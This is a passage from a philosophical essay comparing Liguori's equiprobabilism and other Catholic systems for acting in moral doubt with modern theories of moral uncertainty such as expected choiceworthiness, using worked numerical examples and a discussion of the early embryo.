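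Equiprobabilists concluded that the pope disapproved of the practice their rule forbids. Probabilists did not deny this, but pointed out that he had ordered only freedom to teach. Davis regards the pope's preference as a personal opinion, and takes the Church's later toleration of probabilism, and its popularity with later theologians, as proof that Innocent did not wish to impose the stricter view on the schools. The wording supports the probabilists' account of what Innocent ordered, though it also supports their opponents' account of what he thought. But González is awkward for equiprobabilists to cite, because he was a strict probabiliorist who would not have let anyone act on an equally probable opinion, and Liguori considered him an extremist.

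### Using the rule

Many probabilists thought the strongest objection was that ordinary people cannot tell which of two solidly probable opinions is more probable, and that a moral system should be usable by everyone. Davis makes this objection to probabiliorism, and says that even long reflection often fails to settle which opinion is more probable.

Equiprobabilists reply that nobody has to detect small differences. A person must obey only if, after proper inquiry, the case for the law is notably and certainly stronger, and experts have often done the inquiry already. If he cannot tell, he is free not to obey. This is a good answer when the doubt is whether a law exists, but it is less helpful when the doubt is whether a law has lapsed, because then a person who cannot tell must obey. An expert also cannot advise a man on whether he has already kept his vow.

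Probabilists have a similar difficulty, because someone must decide which opinions are solidly probable. Their critics said that it was easy to find five or six serious authors in favour of almost anything, and that the system therefore led to laxism. Probabilists answered that their conditions for counting an author ruled this out. A confessor who can apply those conditions can probably also recognise a large difference between two opinions.

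Equiprobabilists and probabilists also argued about whether the rules themselves were certain enough to use. A reflex principle is supposed to give a doubtful person certainty that he may act, so a merely probable one is useless. Equiprobabilists said that probabilism failed this requirement because so many theologians rejected it. Probabilists replied that most theologians favoured probabilism, which made it the more probable view, and that equiprobabilists themselves allow people to follow the more probable view.

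Harty gives the equiprobabilist answer that authorities carry no weight once someone has refuted their arguments, and that greater probability is not certainty in any case. Equiprobabilists hold that their own rule is certain in practice, because nearly all theologians accept that one may act when the opinions for and against a law's existence are equally probable.

That agreement covered only what equiprobabilists permit, not what they forbid. It was also fairly new. In 1762 Patuzzi and his party denied that one could act on an equally probable opinion, so Liguori could not have appealed to general consent. He would have had to answer, as probabilists did, that a person can be certain of a principle because he finds the arguments for it conclusive, whatever other theologians think. But Patuzzi was certain of his own principle in the same way. If certainty requires agreement, Liguori's rule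 was not certain when he proposed it, and if conviction is enough, most of the rival rules are certain too.

### Approval and criticism

Rome's approval of Liguori's works shows that a Catholic could hold either probabilism or equiprobabilism, but not which is correct. The approval came in a decree of 18 May 1803, a reply of the Sacred Penitentiary (the Roman tribunal for matters of conscience) of 5 July 1831, the bull of canonisation of 26 May 1839 and apostolic letters of 7 July 1871. Probabilists argued that the Church could not have approved a system that harmed souls, and that the approved works included Liguori's early treatises in favour of probabilism. Equiprobabilists replied that the approved works also included his later treatises against it, and that equiprobabilism, if false, would also do harm by imposing burdens that God had not imposed.

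Some outsiders objected to the honours themselves. The Protestant historian Adolf von Harnack complained that Liguori had taken Augustine's place and brought complete scepticism into Catholic morals. Mausbach quotes him in order to answer him. Harnack's objection was to the whole method of deciding cases by probable opinions, so it would apply equally to the Jesuits.

Catholic theologians continued the dispute into the twentieth century. Wouters and his fellow equiprobabilist Ter Haar argued with the Jesuit Augustin Lehmkuhl, who published a defence of probabilism in 1906. By then many members of Patuzzi's order, the Dominicans, had become equiprobabilists. Harty nevertheless thought the vast majority of nineteenth-century theologians had been probabilists, and Davis doubted a claim that almost everyone had taught equiprobabilism until 1870.

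These judgements complicate the historian Stefania Tutino's account of probabilism's decline. *Uncertainty in post-Reformation Catholicism* (Tutino 2018) presents probabilism as a serious response to the intellectual challenges of its time. Its concluding chapter gives reasons why probabilism is no longer prominent, including the arrival of Liguori's equiprobabilism, the declining influence of the nineteenth-century papal court and the triumph of Descartes's theory of knowledge. If Harty and Davis are right, equiprobabilism did not displace probabilism from the manuals. It may still have weakened probabilism's wider reputation, since the Church's most honoured moral theologian had publicly moved away from probabilism.

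Another criticism is that Liguori spoiled the logic of probabilism, the older system. An AI-generated abstract of Schuessler's *On the anatomy of probabilism* (2005) describes probabilism as a quasi-legal doctrine that put the burden of proof on the moral law. According to the abstract, equiprobabilism gave up this strictly legal structure by bringing back the psychological weighing of probabilities. Liguori does let the weight of argument override liberty's possession, but courts do something similar. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that his claim is more likely than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Liguori's rule for doubts about a law's existence works like this, with a somewhat higher standard of proof. He abandoned the legal model only if a law's existence must be proved with certainty, as Davis thinks it must.

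Other critics think the mistake was to model morality on law. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez (1983) accepts equiprobabilism, but only for positive law, meaning rules that some authority has enacted. He holds that such a rule binds if most expert opinion says it does, but not if opinion is evenly divided or leans the other way. Grisez thinks moral norms are truths about how to live, and that older theologians went wrong by treating them as enacted rules.

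Grisez's procedure for them is stricter. Where the Church has no clear teaching, he tells a Catholic to follow the consensus of theologians. If there is none, the Catholic should refrain from the act unless he would otherwise have a responsibility to do it, in which case he should follow whichever judgement seems more likely to be true. Even when he sets aside a doubtful norm, he is not free to do as he pleases. A man who concludes that it would not be wrong to take a job still needs a good reason to take it, such as supporting his family.

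This distinction shows the weak point in the argument from promulgation. A bishop can fail to publish a fasting rule, and it seems fair that people should not suffer for his failure. It is much less clear what it would mean for the wrongness of a cruel act to be unpublished. Probabilists extended their principle to divine and natural law, arguing that God is no stricter than human legislators, but that assumes an act's wrongness is something a legislator announces. Liguori's case for liberty is therefore stronger for doubts about eating eggs in Lent than for doubts about whether an act is wrong in itself.

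Ogle (2025), in *Veritatis Splendor and the Persistence of the Law-Conscience Binary*, places the difficulty in applying moral laws, since people are often sure of a law but unsure whether it describes what they are about to do. Most people would not call a cashier a thief for handing over his employer's money at gunpoint. If he shot a bystander on the robber's orders, most would call it murder, though they might blame him less. No set of precepts, however detailed, can settle such questions by itself, because someone still has to judge which precept fits the case. Ogle's answer is prudence, the practical wisdom that applies general rules to particular situations, helped by a richer vocabulary of prohibited acts.

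Ogle does not discuss equiprobabilism, but much of what he describes has to happen before anyone can use it. The traveller must know that he is being offered meat before he can wonder whether Friday has begun. Good judgement will often remove the doubt altogether. But Ogle also accepts that virtuous people can disagree about how a precept applies, and a person may see the force of both views and still have to act. Davis asks, as Liguori could have, how someone who relies on honest judgement in each case reaches a conclusion when his honest judgement is that he cannot tell.

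## How does equiprobabilism compare with modern theories of moral uncertainty?

Philosophers outside the Catholic schools took up the problem of acting in moral doubt near the end of the twentieth century, mostly without drawing on Liguori. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) count only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that deal with it at length. They credit Medina, Pascal and Liguori, among others, with extensive earlier discussion of similar issues in a footnote, but set the Catholic debate aside to stay focused. For Liguori, they cite the 1755 edition of the *Moral Theology*, published seven years before he adopted equiprobabilism.

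The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* covers the older debate in a few lines. Its example of a lenient Jesuit rule allows an act if the principle permitting it is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. This rule is closer to Liguori's than to the probabilism most Jesuits defended.

In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli credits Catholic theologians with the first theories of moral uncertainty, and mentions Medina's probabilism but not Liguori. Sepielli thinks the theologians used reflex principles to decide when a person deserves blame, whereas most contemporary writers want a rule to guide action. This contrast is too sharp for Liguori, because the penitent asks about eggs before Lent starts, so the confessor's answer has to guide him as well as excuse him.

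Modern theories address a narrower problem in one respect, because they define moral uncertainty as uncertainty about what is right that would remain even if a person knew all the non-moral facts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Alice, who knows that £20 will buy either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years, but does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. The traveller who doubts his clock is unsure of a fact, so he is not morally uncertain in this sense, but equiprobabilism has an answer for him too.

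### Counting the stakes

MacAskill and colleagues defend the default rule that a person should choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. To find its expected choiceworthiness, she multiplies its choiceworthiness according to each moral theory by her credence in that theory, a number from 0 to 1, and adds the results.

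The rule extends the way people handle ordinary risks. Sepielli supposes that there is a 1-in-1000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years, and that a million-dollar device could deflect it. People should clearly build the device, even though they will almost certainly never need it. If the stakes matter this much in ordinary risks, they may matter just as much when people are unsure what is right.

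Two invented cases show where this differs from equiprobabilism. In both, the numbers measure how much worse an option is than the better one, all things considered.

Suppose a dinner guest can have pork or a bean stew that she would enjoy slightly less. Her credence is 0.5 that a moral law forbids eating pigs. If it does, the pork scores −100 and the stew 0. If there is no such law, the pork scores 0 and the stew −1. The expected score is −50 for the pork and −0.5 for the stew, so she should have the stew if she is maximizing expected score. But an equiprobabilist would let her eat the pork, because she doubts whether the law exists and the two opinions are equally probable.

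Another woman is at her brother's wedding dinner in a town that is keeping a minor local fast. Her credence that the fast binds visitors is 0.6. If it does, eating is a small fault and scores −1. If it does not, refusing the food needlessly spoils the day and scores −10. Eating has an expected score of −0.6 and refusing has one of −4, so she should eat if she maximizes expected score. An equiprobabilist would tell her to fast if the opinion for the law is notably and certainly more probable. A credence of 0.6 may not be enough for that, but the two rules would disagree at 0.8, where eating has an expected score of −0.8 and refusing has one of −2.

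Let *p* be the credence that the law binds, *b* the badness of breaking it and *c* the badness of abstaining needlessly. Acting scores −*pb* and abstaining scores −(1 − *p*)*c*, so acting is better when *p*/(1 − *p*) is less than *c*/*b*. The guest may eat the pork only if her credence in the law is below about 0.01, and the woman at the wedding may eat if hers is below about 0.91, whereas equiprobabilism uses the same cut-off for both.

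The formula also shows how bad needless abstinence must be, compared with breaking the law, for Liguori's cut-offs to be correct. He gave no figures, but suppose that "clearly more probable" starts at a probability of 0.7. On Thursday night the traveller may then eat his ham unless the probability that Friday has begun reaches 0.7, which is correct if needless abstinence is about 2.3 times as bad as breaking the law. On Friday night he may eat only if the probability that the law still binds is 0.3 or less, which is correct if needless abstinence is about 0.43 times as bad. The ham and the law are the same on both nights, so the two values should be too, but no single pair justifies both cut-offs.

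### Two modern rules that ignore the stakes

Under some modern rules, as under Liguori's, the stakes make no difference. Under one of these, My Favourite Theory, a person should follow the moral theory she has most credence in and disregard the rest. When there are only two theories, this gives nearly the same advice as equiprobabilism does for doubts about whether a law exists. However, Liguori leaves a person free when the theories tie or when the one supporting the law is only slightly more probable.

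With more theories, the two rules can give different answers. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that forbids an act and 0.3 in each of two theories that permit it for different reasons. Her favourite theory forbids the act, but an equiprobabilist would let her go ahead because the case for liberty has a total credence of 0.6. Liguori's rule does better here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to following one's favourite theory because a person may spread her credence over so many variants that her favourite has less than one per cent of it. Equiprobabilism avoids this difficulty because it compares the whole case for a particular law with the whole case against it.

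Under My Favourite Option, a person should choose whatever is most likely to be permissible. In disputes between law and liberty, this amounts to tutiorism. The guest may eat the stew whether or not the law binds her, so the stew is certain to be permissible and the pork is not. The same reasoning rules out any act that might be prohibited, however improbable the prohibition. Rome condemned that conclusion in 1690. The result depends on the theologians' view that a free person may do either thing. MacAskill and colleagues generally call an option permissible only if no alternative is more choiceworthy. On that definition, if the guest is free, the stew is impermissible because it is slightly worse than the pork, so My Favourite Option no longer automatically selects it.

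Ignoring stakes can also lead to worse results over a series of choices. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* shows that My Favourite Theory sometimes prescribes a series of choices with less expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory in which the person has any credence. My Favourite Option and several other rules that avoid comparing value across theories have the same fault.

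A similar case arises for equiprobabilism. Suppose a man divides his credence equally among three theories and can do any of three acts. Each theory forbids a different act and permits the other two. A forbidden act scores −10, a permitted one scores 1, and abstaining scores 0. For each act, two-thirds of his credence favors liberty, so the rule lets him do all three. But if he does, then on every theory he has done one forbidden act and two permitted ones, for a total of −8, which is worse than the 0 he would have scored by doing nothing.

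Probabilists partly solved this problem by banning the use of opposed probabilities on the same occasion. The ban stops the man from doing all three acts in one evening, but it is less clear that it would stop him from doing them over a year.

### Compensationism

A later Catholic system, compensationism, came much closer to the modern view. Compensationists held that a doubtful law binds imperfectly because it is imperfectly known. According to Connell's *Compensationism*, a person must normally obey such a law but may risk a material sin if he has sufficient reason. How much reason he needs depends on the circumstances, especially the gravity of the law and the probability of the opinion for liberty. A compensationist may therefore forbid someone to follow an equally probable opinion in one case and allow a less probable one in another.

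This gives the same answers as expected choiceworthiness in both invented cases, because a slight preference for pork is a poor reason to risk a grave wrong, while a brother's wedding is a good reason to risk a small one.

| Rule | Pork or stew (credence in the law 0.5) | Wedding dinner (credence in the law 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | have the stew | eat |
| My Favourite Theory | no verdict, because the theories tie | fast |
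| My Favourite Option | have the stew | fast |
| Equiprobabilism | may eat the pork | must fast, if the difference is clear |
| Compensationism | must have the stew | may eat |

Even the compensationists' presumption in favour of obedience has a modern counterpart. If a person gains nothing by an act, *c* is zero, and under expected choiceworthiness she should avoid the act if there is any chance that it is wrong. But a compensationist permits an act if there is enough reason for it, while expected choiceworthiness requires whichever option scores best.

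Compensationism attracted few followers. The most prominent in the twentieth century was the Dominican Dominic Prümmer. Connell explains that the theory won little support because it was too difficult to work out the compensating benefits in each case. Critics of expected choiceworthiness make much the same complaint.

### The early embryo

The stakes are hardest to ignore when the doubt is whether an act would kill a person. A Vatican declaration on abortion from the 1970s left open when the soul enters the embryo, but taught that it was gravely sinful even to risk murder. Tauer (1984), in *The Tradition of Probabilism and the Moral Status of the Early Embryo*, argues that this teaching misapplied the Church's own methods for resolving doubt.

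Tauer argues that the declaration, despite first appearances, is not the rigorism that Rome had condemned, because the manuals treated doubts of fact differently where human life was at risk. A hunter who sees something move in the bushes may not shoot if it could be a man. The declaration seems to apply the same reasoning to the embryo.

Tauer replies that the manuals' doubts of fact all concern things someone could in principle observe, such as what is in the bushes or in a bottle. Nobody can observe when a soul arrives. People ask about it to find out how far the commandment against killing extends, so Tauer classes it as a doubt of law, to which equiprobabilism applies. The Church had relied on probable opinions to settle other limits of that commandment, in self-defence, capital punishment and war.

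Tauer then compares the opinions. For about two weeks after fertilisation, an embryo can split into twins, and two embryos can fuse into one. Catholic teaching holds that a soul cannot divide or merge, so Tauer takes twinning and fusion as strong evidence that no soul is yet present. Aquinas's view that a human soul needs a suitably developed body also supports this conclusion. Liguori wrote that the fetus is certainly not animated before it is formed. Tauer concludes that the case for liberty is at least as strong as the case against it, and that some early abortions would be permissible, especially for compelling or adequate reasons. Equiprobabilism does not require such reasons when the opinions are equal. Mentioning them brings Tauer's position closer to compensationism.

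In his encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), John Paul II maintains that the embryo is a human individual from fertilisation, but adds that so much is at stake that "the mere probability that a human person is involved" would justify an absolute prohibition on killing it. This argument does not depend on whether the doubt is one of fact or of law.

That makes it harder for Tauer to answer. If there is one chance in ten that the hunter will kill a person and one chance in ten that an abortion will, the two risks seem equally serious, even though only the hunter could check. In general, Sepielli thinks people should treat moral and factual uncertainty more or less the same way. Someone who agrees has no reason to apply equiprobabilism to the embryo but not to the bushes. Sepielli also cites Alexander Guerrero's principle "Don't Know, Don't Kill", under which a person is blameworthy for killing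 something that might have moral status.

However, expected choiceworthiness does not support an absolute prohibition. If there is a one in ten chance that the fetus is a person, the theory favours abstaining only if killing a person would be more than nine times as bad as wrongly refusing the abortion. Many people would accept that ratio in most cases, but a grave threat to the mother's life might lower it. John Paul II rejects such weighing because he holds that no reason can justify deliberately killing an innocent human being.

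Tauer also objects that a mere possibility cannot create a strict duty, since some reputable ethicists extend the law against killing to dolphins, chimpanzees and pigs. Tauer quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who recommends giving the pig the benefit of the doubt. Most Catholic moralists eat pork, so they need either a reason to think the law is much less likely to protect pigs than embryos or a rule that disregards low probabilities.

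Tauer gives two examples of theologians using probable opinions even where basic rights were in question: the castration of boys for church choirs, which 32 popes accepted over 300 years, and disputes over which kinds of slavery were lawful. Tauer grants that people now think the lenient opinion was clearly wrong in both cases. The examples support Tauer's argument as precedents, but they are also reasons to distrust any rule that ignores how much an opinion favoring liberty would harm others if it were mistaken.

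### Comparing values and limiting demands

Critics of expected choiceworthiness doubt that anyone can supply the scores assumed in the invented cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who can save five people by killing one, and who is evenly split between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. She has to decide whether four extra deaths are worse under utilitarianism than a forbidden killing is under the other theory, but neither theory has a unit for measuring the other's verdicts.

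One proposal starts from what the theories have in common. Two theories may agree that slightly raising farm workers' wages does a little good and that paying for cruelty to human beings is terribly wrong, and disagree only about whether buying factory-farmed meat is more like the first or the second. Sepielli once thought that the shared ranking fixed a common scale, but Toby Ord and Brian Hedden pointed out that two theories can agree that one gap in value is ten times another even if both gaps are much larger on one theory than on the other.

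In his revised answer, Sepielli looks at what a doubtful person has in mind. A student who learns about factory farming may come to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. She then concludes that factory farming might be very bad, not that cruelty to humans might be trivial. The comparison is therefore already part of the views she is undecided between. This is convincing for the student, but it helps less when someone is torn between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

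Ted Lockhart proposed a rule that treats the gap between the best and worst options in each situation as equally large on every theory. In the pork case, this would erase the difference between −100 and −1, leaving the guest with a tie. Sepielli objects that such a rule imposes a comparison without showing that the comparison is true.

Equiprobabilism requires neither a common scale of value nor exact credences, only a judgement about whether one opinion is clearly more probable. This is an advantage for a person torn between very different theories. It mattered less to Liguori, whose colleagues largely shared one moral outlook and already distinguished grave laws from light ones. The compensationists could use that distinction, and he could have too.

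The rule also limits what people in doubt are obliged to do. If Alice is evenly divided about whether she must buy the bed nets, Liguori's rule lets her go to the restaurant. Maximising expected choiceworthiness will probably require her to give the money away, since protecting eight children from malaria matters much more than a pleasant meal. The same reasoning will apply to the next £20, and so on until she is giving up far more than a meal out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that maximising theories like this seem to leave no room for acts that are good but beyond duty.

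Schuessler (2024) finds in *Casuistry, Probabilism and the Demandingness of Morality* that scholastic theologians deliberately tried to limit the demands on ordinary Christians, and that probabilists went further than their opponents. Most theologians let people choose something merely good over the morally best. Some also let them choose a less likely but defensible opinion over the most likely one if it was more expedient, which Schuessler calls epistemic satisficing. Liguori's later rule allows very little of this, because a person must obey once the opinion for the law is clearly more probable. Under his rule, Alice may decline to give when she is evenly divided, but not if she becomes fairly sure that she ought to give.

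Another attraction of equiprobabilism is that remote possibilities cannot dominate a person's decisions. If there is no limit to how bad an act might be, even a tiny credence in a theory that condemns it severely enough can outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Some would ignore very small probabilities, but critics reply that any cut-off is arbitrary and that small risks add up over time. Equiprobabilism also has a cut-off, which is so high that it lets people disregard an even chance of a terrible wrong as well as a one-in-a-million chance.

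### Uncertainty about the rule itself

A person who is unsure about morality may also be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or follow her favourite theory. She may then be unsure how to handle that doubt, and so on without end. The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the search for rules for acting under moral uncertainty.

Catholic theologians faced the same regress when they required a reflex principle to be certain. Sepielli thinks the regress need not be a problem for a theory of blame, because a rule can determine whether someone is blameworthy even if she doubts the rule. The theologians could not use this solution because they forbade acting in practical doubt, so the person herself had to be certain of the rule.

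Sepielli has two replies to the regress. Rules at higher and higher levels may come to agree on what to do, or at least rule out some acts, even if a person never becomes certain of any of the rules. If they do neither, she has to make a "leap of faith".

The Catholic systems agree in some cases. If the opinion for liberty is certainly much more probable, probabiliorists, equiprobabilists and probabilists all let a person act, so he need not decide which of them is right. But if the two opinions are equally probable, a probabiliorist forbids what the other two allow. Suppose the person thinks probabiliorism slightly more likely to be correct than its lenient rivals, and applies each system to the choice between systems. A probabiliorist will tell him to follow the stricter rule, since the lenient ones are less probable. An equiprobabilist will let him follow a lenient rule because the difference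 is slight, and so will a probabilist if that rule is solidly probable. The original disagreement reappears one level up, and at every higher level as long as his credences stay the same.

Someone who cannot settle on a rule can still leave the eggs or the ham alone and be certain that he does no wrong. Cases in the modern literature don't always allow this. The woman who must kill one person or let five die has no safe opinion to follow, because each choice is wrong under one of her theories.
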